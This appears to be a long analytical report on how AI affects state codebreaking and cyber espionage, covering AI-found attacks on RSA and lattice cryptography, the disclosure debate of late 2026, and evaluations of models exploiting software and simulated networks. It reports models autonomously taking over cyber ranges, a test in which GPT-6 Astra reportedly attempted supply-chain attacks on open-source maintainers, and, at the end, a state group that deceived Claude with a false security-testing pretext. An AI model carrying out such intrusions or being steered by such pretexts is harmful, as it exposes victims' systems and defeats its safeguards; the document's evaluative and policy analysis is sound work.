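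The gap between 896 and 2,048 bits is much larger than it looks. Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 2^80 operations and a 2,048-bit key about 2^112, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, so doubling the length makes the job about four billion times harder. Making the number field sieve ten times faster would barely narrow that gap, and closing it would require a much better algorithm. Google Research published new factoring results on 25 November, but according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian news report, they concern subexponential algorithms, the class that already includes the number field sieve, and do not break RSA.

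The most original attack on RSA in 2026 came from researchers in San Diego and Nancy who worked without AI. They found a way to forge signatures without factoring the key. The attack takes about 2^65 operations for a 1,024-bit key, and they carried it out on a university cluster. The attacker must first get the key's owner to process an enormous number of raw inputs, without the fixed padding that most signature software adds. The researchers wrote all their code by hand, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). One of them, Nadia Heninger, said that AI tools and graphics chips would almost certainly reduce the cost further.

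Agents at Google DeepMind reported progress on RSA forgery about a month later, in joint work with researchers from the University of California San Diego and Inria, the French institute behind the Nancy group. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) credits them with a 1,600-fold improvement on the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys. They also proved that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the data being signed. In a rerun of a benchmark that others had already solved, the new method needed 3.5 times less processor time, a much smaller gain. The work does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more.

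### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from an unreleased Claude model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 independent cryptographers including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, published a technical assessment the same day. Some of its members had received the results two weeks earlier.

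The main paper describes an attack for quantum computers on some of the structured-lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two numbers determine its cost. One is n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the other is k, the number of polynomials that make up a component of the key. Leaving out minor factors, CIRG gives the running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. If k stays the same, this is a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

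In a simplified version, if n is 1,024, then n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, is 2^100, while the exponential 2^n is 2^1024. If n is about a million, the two figures are 2^400 and 2^1,000,000. Cryptographers had believed that making the polynomials longer would add security quickly, even against a quantum computer, but the new attack shows that it does so slowly.

The attack doesn't break the standards at the sizes in use. One reason is the multiplier in the exponent. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, for which n^(log n) is only 2^64, but poly(k) and other constants multiply the 64, and a multiplier of 16 is enough to take the total past 2^1000. CIRG, which used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, put the figure far above that. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and no quantum computer.

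The second reason is that the standards' designers reached higher security levels by raising k, while keeping the polynomial length n at 256. Because poly(k) is in the exponent, the amount of computation the new attack needs rises steeply with k. A scheme that lengthened its polynomials instead would be more vulnerable to the attack.

The result still weakens the case for structured lattices, because the attack exploits the algebraic pattern that makes them efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that someone might find further weaknesses, and said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. CIRG expects improved versions of the attack soon, but says it is unclear whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography,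 at the highest security level each application can support, because a far smaller quantum computer than this attack needs could break RSA and elliptic curves.

The other findings were mostly reassuring. The model found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern. The remaining three papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security.

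Recent attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers come from a separate line of work, which relies on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is a conjecture about a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a solver has to set true-or-false switches so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves at most three switches. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. Computer scientists had based many claims about the difficulty of other problems on it.

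CIRG describes the lattice attacks that follow from the refutation as slightly subexponential, meaning the computation they require grows a little more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. In theory, this is a much smaller gain than the quasi-polynomial one, but it doesn't depend on a machine that nobody has built. CIRG mentions these attacks only to distinguish them from Anthropic's and doesn't estimate the computation they would need at practical sizes, where they may well be slower than existing methods.

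### Known tools or new ideas

If AI can only apply known methods more thoroughly, it should be most effective against ciphers that few people have examined. If it can also invent methods, decades of expert study don't show that a public-key system is safe, and the capability premise is much stronger.

Green argued in July on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, only a better use of existing tools. The history supports this view. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown what an automorphism would do, and NIST had asked researchers to look harder at the problem on which HAWK relies. The AES attack likewise adds a step to a series that began in 2008. Green did not yet see any sign of the intuition needed for a real advance against symmetric ciphers.

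The description is less dismissive than it sounds, because much human cryptanalysis also consists of finding the missing link between published results. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers still lost their place in the competition. The quasi-polynomial attack came four months after Green's assessment and fits it less well, because it overturned a belief about how lattice security grows. It is also the result furthest from practical use.

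On the public evidence, the capability premise holds for research but not yet for reading a rival's messages. AI can now produce a publishable attack with a week of computing and $100,000, which is a trivial sum for a government. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. That rate of improvement gives a government more reason to worry than any single result does.

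### Checking the results

Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent much of their several hundred hours learning the field. But the attack is also hard to check, because nobody can run a calculation of 2^89 steps.

Nasr and Carlini checked the attack piece by piece. They proved that the right key always produces a match in the table, and wrote a computer-checked proof that wrong keys rarely do. They timed the two basic operations whose running times make up the total. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. It was slower than trying every key, but the test showed that the parts work together. Green still doubted whether the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail of a real implementation.

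Computer-checked proofs help, but experts still have to read the theorem's statement, because a valid proof of a badly stated theorem can establish the wrong thing. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released such proofs for the main lattice claims. The proofs cannot establish what resources the attack would need in practice. Free Press Journal's *Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that quantum results are hard to verify because the machines don't exist yet.

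Mistaken claims also take up experts' time. Keyfactor, a security company, lists a paper of 31 July whose argument, if correct, would have weakened the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against quantum computers. Three other researchers refuted it about two weeks later. On NIST's mailing list, Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that every AI-assisted attack come with a computer-checked proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Daniel Apon wanted a common standard for judging such claims before there are too many for reviewers to handle.

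This bottleneck affects theoretical results far more than practical ones. Anyone can confirm the HAWK-256 and LEA attacks by choosing a random key and waiting a few hours for the program to recover it. An intelligence agency trying to read real messages could test a working attack just as easily, without having to persuade a reviewer.

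## What a secret code break is worth to a state

An intelligence agency that learned to read its rivals' messages would not publish a paper about it, so the published attacks cannot show how much AI might help a state break codes. The case for a race depends on what a state could do with a code break that nobody else knew about.

### Ultra

The best-documented case is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians worked out how to read Enigma messages in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park then decrypted messages on a very large scale. Harry Hinsley, who served there and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can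 test his estimate, but few historians doubt that the gain was large.

A state could lose a code break overnight. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could hardly read their messages for the next ten months. The British therefore worked hard to hide their source. When decrypts revealed a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent an aircraft to fly over it before attacking, so that the crews would report being spotted by a plane. German naval investigators asked several times whether the enemy was reading Enigma, and each time blamed something else, such as radar or spies.

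Codebreakers also need messages to read. Before the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, German commanders kept strict radio silence and sent orders by courier and landline, and the attack surprised the Allies. And good intelligence does not help a side too weak to use it. Decrypts gave the British a detailed picture of the German plan to invade Crete in May 1941, but they still lost the island.

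While the British worked on Enigma, German naval codebreakers were reading the cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys, and both navies still trusted their broken ciphers. The Allies discovered that theirs was compromised largely from hints in decrypted U-boat messages, and replaced it in June 1943.

### If one state could break RSA-2048

Suppose a state finds a way to work out the private key behind any 2,048-bit RSA public key, for $10 million of computing per key. With a budget of $1 billion a year, it could break 100 keys a year. Many millions of such keys are in use, so it would have to choose its targets carefully.

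The state could read any email encrypted to a key it had broken, including old messages it had stored. It would gain less from web traffic than headlines suggest. Browsers used to encrypt each session's symmetric key with the website's RSA key, so breaking that one key would decrypt years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's main security protocol, dropped that method in 2018. The browser and the site now agree on a new key for each connection, using elliptic curves or ML-KEM, and the site uses its RSA key only to sign. A state that broke the RSA key could impersonate the site, but it would have to interfere with live connections, which is riskier than listening.

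Forging software updates might be worth more to the state than reading messages. Many manufacturers sign their updates with RSA, and a forged update would give the state access to everything on the computers that accepted it. But the most secret networks would be hard to reach by either method. American rules for classified and military systems already require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits where they allow RSA at all, and Chinese government systems increasingly use China's own algorithms. Contractors, banks, smaller governments and officials' private accounts would be easier targets.

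Rivals would have few ways to notice the break. A signature made with a stolen or calculated private key is identical to a genuine one. Rivals might become suspicious, as German officers did, if the state's forces kept turning up in the right place. They might also learn of the break from a spy or find the same method themselves.

The state could also reveal a code break by protecting its own systems. If it knew that RSA-2048 was unsafe, it would want to replace it, and outsiders would see the change. In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which also protects American codes, announced that it would move to quantum-resistant methods. Cryptographers spent months guessing what the agency knew, and some suspected a secret attack on elliptic curves, though no evidence for one emerged.

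A change of cipher would end most forgery, because a forged RSA signature is useless once computers stop accepting RSA. The exceptions are devices with the signature check built into the hardware. The NSA warns that these may need costly replacement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The change would also protect new messages, but not those the state had already recorded.

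### Harvest now, decrypt later

This is why agencies store encrypted traffic that they cannot read, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". It works because a sender who switches to a better encryption method cannot change the copies a rival has already stored.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to change ciphers, and z the number of years until someone can break the present one. An organisation is in trouble if

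x + y > z

If a ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years and it needs five years to change ciphers, a break at any time in the next 30 years would expose some cables that must still be secret. A login session that ended last year, by contrast, is worth nothing to a spy. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, makes this distinction in an interview with Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

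American codebreakers did something similar in a programme later known as Venona, which began work in 1943 on stored Soviet telegrams. Soviet clerks had encrypted the telegrams with one-time pads, a method that is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the pad twice, but the manufacturer had duplicated some pages. In December 1946 the Americans read a telegram from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. Moscow learned of the programme from its own agents within a few years and could improve its ciphers, but it could not take back the old telegrams, and analysts kept working on them until 1980.

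In the 2020s officials worried mainly that adversaries would use quantum computers to decrypt archives of stolen data. A mathematical shortcut found by AI would let them do the same, possibly sooner, because it might not need a new kind of machine. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, said of the discoveries announced in December 2026 that data adversaries had already stolen was "on an even tighter clock than before" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

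### The rumours of November 2026

The opacity premise was tested publicly in late 2026, when outsiders, presumably including foreign governments, had to work out whether an American company had broken the internet's encryption.

According to Knodel, *Nature* published an article on 26 November that speculated about a devastating breakthrough. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, people on social media began saying that Anthropic's AI had broken RSA-2048. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* recounts that Elon Musk added that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had done it. Meanwhile CIRG, the group of cryptographers assessing Anthropic's lattice results, put up a website that listed its eminent members and promised a statement. Knodel notes the irony that people took a group set up to give calm advice as a sign of catastrophe.

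Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. They were not about RSA and had no practical effect, and for two days the rumour looked like a misunderstanding.

Then, on 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American developers of "SI", or "super intelligence", the government's new term for advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", but expected such capabilities to reach cybercriminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

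The NSA used sharper language in its own release that day. It told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*) and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two documents are compatible, because an attack that cost millions of dollars per key would not be a widespread threat but could be a serious one to a defence ministry.

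The NSA's accompanying guidance lists cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The NSA had set the same minimum key length years earlier, so this allowance would give a foreign analyst only weak evidence that the new attacks are limited to shorter keys.

Specialists disagreed about what the warning meant. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected it to Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin were more doubtful, because the NSA had referred to several companies and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, added to the confusion by writing that his company had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

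On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. This reassured people who had already moved to the new methods but did little to reassure those still using RSA or elliptic curves.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the mystery in a joint statement. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly, but would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National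 Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid".

The rumour was wrong about RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have broken, but right that there was a secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government and the laboratories had been discussing it since the summer. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not name his sources, and the companies have confirmed only the outline. If he is right, the main obstacle is the cost of computing power, and governments can spend far more than criminals can.

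Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its models on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. AFP's account in The Standard adds that he warned a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". VandeHei writes that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. AFP took the companies' statement of 5 December as a sign that they were still testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But AFP relied on a sentence saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which was the companies' summary of an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.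 The companies did write that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they did not say how far those tests now go.

The episode supports the opacity premise, since even professional cryptographers could not tell from the outside what had happened. The uncertainty also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that one American official felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food". But the secret lasted only months. By December people at two or three companies, several American agencies and a British one knew about it, and each was a possible source for a foreign spy. Beijing also now knows that there is something to find, which helps it because researchers work harder on a problem once they know it has a solution. The model did the same after first calling AES hopeless.

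### The race to change ciphers

The United States had already sped up its move away from RSA and elliptic curves. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. One of its stated reasons is that encrypted data harvested now could be decrypted later with quantum computers. In a memo two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the president's budget office told departments how to carry out the order.

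According to Matishak and Martin, agencies must protect key agreement on their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, and have until 2035 to finish the rest. Otto instead says the order moves the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), fits Matishak and Martin's account better, because it applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to "high value assets". New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Britain wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035.

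Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have moved much faster. They had planned to migrate their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. They may be hurrying partly because they are attractive targets for spies, and a young company can replace its systems more easily than a government can. Still, the new schedule suggests that they consider 2030 too late.

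A secret break loses value each time a system switches to new encryption. If most valuable traffic has moved off RSA by 2030, a state that breaks RSA in 2027 gets three years of new messages on top of its archive of intercepted ones, while a state that breaks it in 2029 gets only one. This weakens the lead premise over the long run, but in the short run it gives codebreakers a reason to hurry.

Migration may also be slow. Jeffrey Hoffstein, a pioneer of lattice cryptography, told AFP that when he urges banks to switch, "all one gets back is a big yawn". Embedded devices and poorer countries will probably switch last.

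### Using a break or disclosing it

A state that finds a break can exploit it quietly or warn people so they can change ciphers, but it cannot do both for long. In 1927 British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, and Britain lost its best source on Soviet diplomacy.

Britain had little reason to warn anyone about Enigma, because its own forces used a different machine. Today rivals depend on many of the same algorithms, so a state that keeps a break secret leaves its own banks, companies and officials exposed to anyone else who finds it. Suppose a state gains 10 units a year from reading its rivals' messages, but would lose 50 units a year if a rival used the same break against it. Since disclosure would prevent both the gain and the loss, secrecy is the better choice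 only if the chance that a rival has the break is below one in five.

A state can improve these odds by protecting its own systems first without explaining why. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing DES, the cipher that preceded AES, discovered a powerful method of attack that the NSA already knew. They strengthened DES against it and, at the agency's request, kept the method secret. Academic researchers rediscovered and published it around 1990, so the NSA kept its lead for more than fifteen years.

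In 2026 the American government warned everyone to change ciphers but withheld the methods for breaking the old ones. Chinese officials can read the warning as easily as American bankers can, so the NSA gave up some future intelligence, unless it expected most of its targets to ignore the advice. It may have had little choice, since several companies already knew about the break and the secret was unlikely to last.

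The NSA could keep the attack on DES secret because hardly anyone outside government worked on such problems. Private companies now make the discoveries, sell similar models to the public and compete to publish first, which is the best reason to doubt that one state could keep a monopoly on a break found with AI. Two of these companies found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other. If their Chinese competitors are less than a year behind, a rival might find the same weaknesses well before most of the world has changed ciphers.

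But the companies disclosed the weaknesses only to the American government. For several months American agencies, and later at least one British agency, knew of flaws in systems that other countries were still using. No evidence has emerged that the NSA exploited them, but none would be expected if it had. Chinese officials have to allow for the possibility that it did, and they cannot count on an American company to warn them next time. They could reasonably conclude that China needs its own models to find such weaknesses, even if any lead those models gave it would last only a few months.

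## AI in cyber attack

A state that cannot break a rival's encryption may still be able to read its messages by breaking into a computer where someone has decrypted them. AI has improved this kind of attack much faster than it has improved codebreaking. In April 2026 one model could take over a small, weakly defended test network in three out of ten attempts. By December two newer models could take over a much better defended network in every run they finished. But no people were defending either network. Governments have also revealed very little about how they use such models.

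### Espionage, sabotage and preparation for war

Most state hacking is espionage. Governments complain about it but rarely treat it as an act of war, partly because nearly all of them do it. In 2015 American officials announced that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. The officials suspected China, and James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

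Sabotage means disabling a system or damaging the equipment it controls. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Sabotage tends to reveal the intrusion, so the attacker may get only one chance.

A state can also break into a power grid or a telephone network without disrupting it, and keep its access for a future war. In February 2024 American agencies accused a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon of doing this to energy, water, transport and communications companies. In some cases the group had kept its access for at least five years.

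The victim of an intrusion often cannot tell espionage from preparation for war, because both start with the same hidden access. A state may even break into a rival's network defensively, to find out what attacks the rival is planning. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name. It is a security dilemma in which neither side can easily show that its intentions are limited.

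### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which attackers learn what systems the target runs, who works there and where it keeps the information they want. They then need initial access to some part of the network, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee they have deceived. The first computer they reach is seldom the one they want, so they have to gain wider permissions and move through the network before they can copy the files or do the damage. They also have to avoid detection, sometimes for years.

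AI first helped with the stages of an attack that involve a lot of reading and writing. In 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was already making attackers better at reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, it expected the benefit to be uneven and to come from improving existing techniques. Since then, models have also become good at finding software flaws, turning them into working attacks and moving through a network.

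Attackers can benefit from AI while still using familiar methods. In the NCSC's latest annual figures, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in an application open to the internet, a deceptive message, misuse of a real account, or a remote-access service. Tom Lovell of the IT company Infinity Group says in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can look for these openings. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

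Other parts of an operation depend less on skill with computers. Many military and industrial networks have no direct connection to the internet, so an attacker may need an insider or a compromised supplier. Sabotage also requires detailed knowledge of the target. The makers of Stuxnet had to know which controllers ran the centrifuges and how the centrifuges would fail, and they reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type.

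Timing also matters in cyber attacks. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some used by Ukraine's armed forces, about an hour before it invaded in February 2022. The hackers needed to have access ready when the army moved, and a better AI model would not have given them the date. According to a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, if attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders.

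These limits matter most for the "splendid first cyber strike" that Jim Mitre described to the Senate, which would require sabotaging many different systems at about the same time. AI might find the flaws quickly, but the attacker would still need access to each system, an understanding of what it controls and some confidence that the damage would last. The limits matter less for espionage, because a spy who fails to get into one ministry can try another.

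### Finding flaws and writing exploits

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. Good exploits have long been scarce. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for one that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Rich intelligence agencies can afford to buy exploits or to employ the few people who can write them. This is one of their main advantages, and a model that can write exploits threatens it.

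*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 7 April 2026, reports a sudden improvement in this ability. Anthropic repeated a test based on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's other defences, so the exploits would not have worked against an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

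The model also found previously unknown flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran it a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash computers remotely, along with several dozen lesser problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

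Anthropic believed Mythos Preview had found thousands more serious vulnerabilities. Outside experts had so far checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look for a flaw overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will also build a good hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to.

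Universities soon produced harder tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine using 21 of the flaws. Only one other model had done so with any of them, and it used two. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score later that year.

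ExploitGym, a larger test from four research institutions, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also captured another 69 targets by some other route. The basic version of the test switches off several defences that a real target would have.

In both tests, the model is told where the flaw is, and finding it is a large part of the work. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, instead asks them to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, each roughly double GPT-5.6 Sol's rate or more. Astra solved none in the top category, "elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium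 ones, so the labels may not reflect what is hard for an AI. In separate tests that required carrying out an attack from planning to completion, Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for Sol.

OpenAI has designated Astra as its first model at "Critical", the highest danger level in its own safety rules, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. The label applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

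In April, sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its release did not cause a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI released its model with safeguards against misuse, and victims may not discover espionage for years. But the comparison does count against the lead premise, because Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to release, and within weeks a competitor had one about as good.

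### Attacks on simulated networks

An attacker who has an exploit still has to get through the rest of the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

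Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's multi-step network attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network was an easy target because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test individual skills. No model could solve these puzzles before April 2025.

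Small improvements in reliability can greatly raise the chance of completing an attack with many steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and must stop if it fails at one. With a 95 percent chance at each step, it would finish the attack about 19 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent if the chance were 98 percent. Real models can go back and try again, but this effect may help explain why success can rise suddenly after a long period of failure.

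AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that imitates ordinary office computers.

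AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make it nearly three times longer in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make it nearly six times longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

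The institute therefore built a harder range, called Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with modern protections and separate zones for office work, administration and research. Its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

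On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research zone in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models started with no passwords and were given only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

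A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 each, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts, so computing costs would hardly limit even a small country. A state would more likely run short of people to choose targets, obtain access and interpret the stolen data.

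### How far the tests apply to real networks

AISI listed many reservations about the result. It had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions of its models. The range had automatic protection on each computer but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows defence was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most company networks today, did not rely on cloud services.

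A mistake in the set-up also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems from the start. AISI had intended to measure how they would get there (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026, and accompanying report). The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network, but poor evidence of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

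Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. An intruder who works quickly but sets off alerts might finish before anyone reacts at a company that checks them once a day, but might last only minutes on a network that people watch around the clock. None of the published tests directly measures whether AI can evade a capable security team, which matters a great deal for attacks on military networks.

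The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could each improve its performance, and an intelligence agency would have all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. The capability premise is therefore much better supported for cyber operations than for codebreaking, at least for attacks on ordinary companies and government offices.

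### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a state using AI agents for hacking began in September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had convinced Claude that it was working for a security firm carrying out defensive tests.

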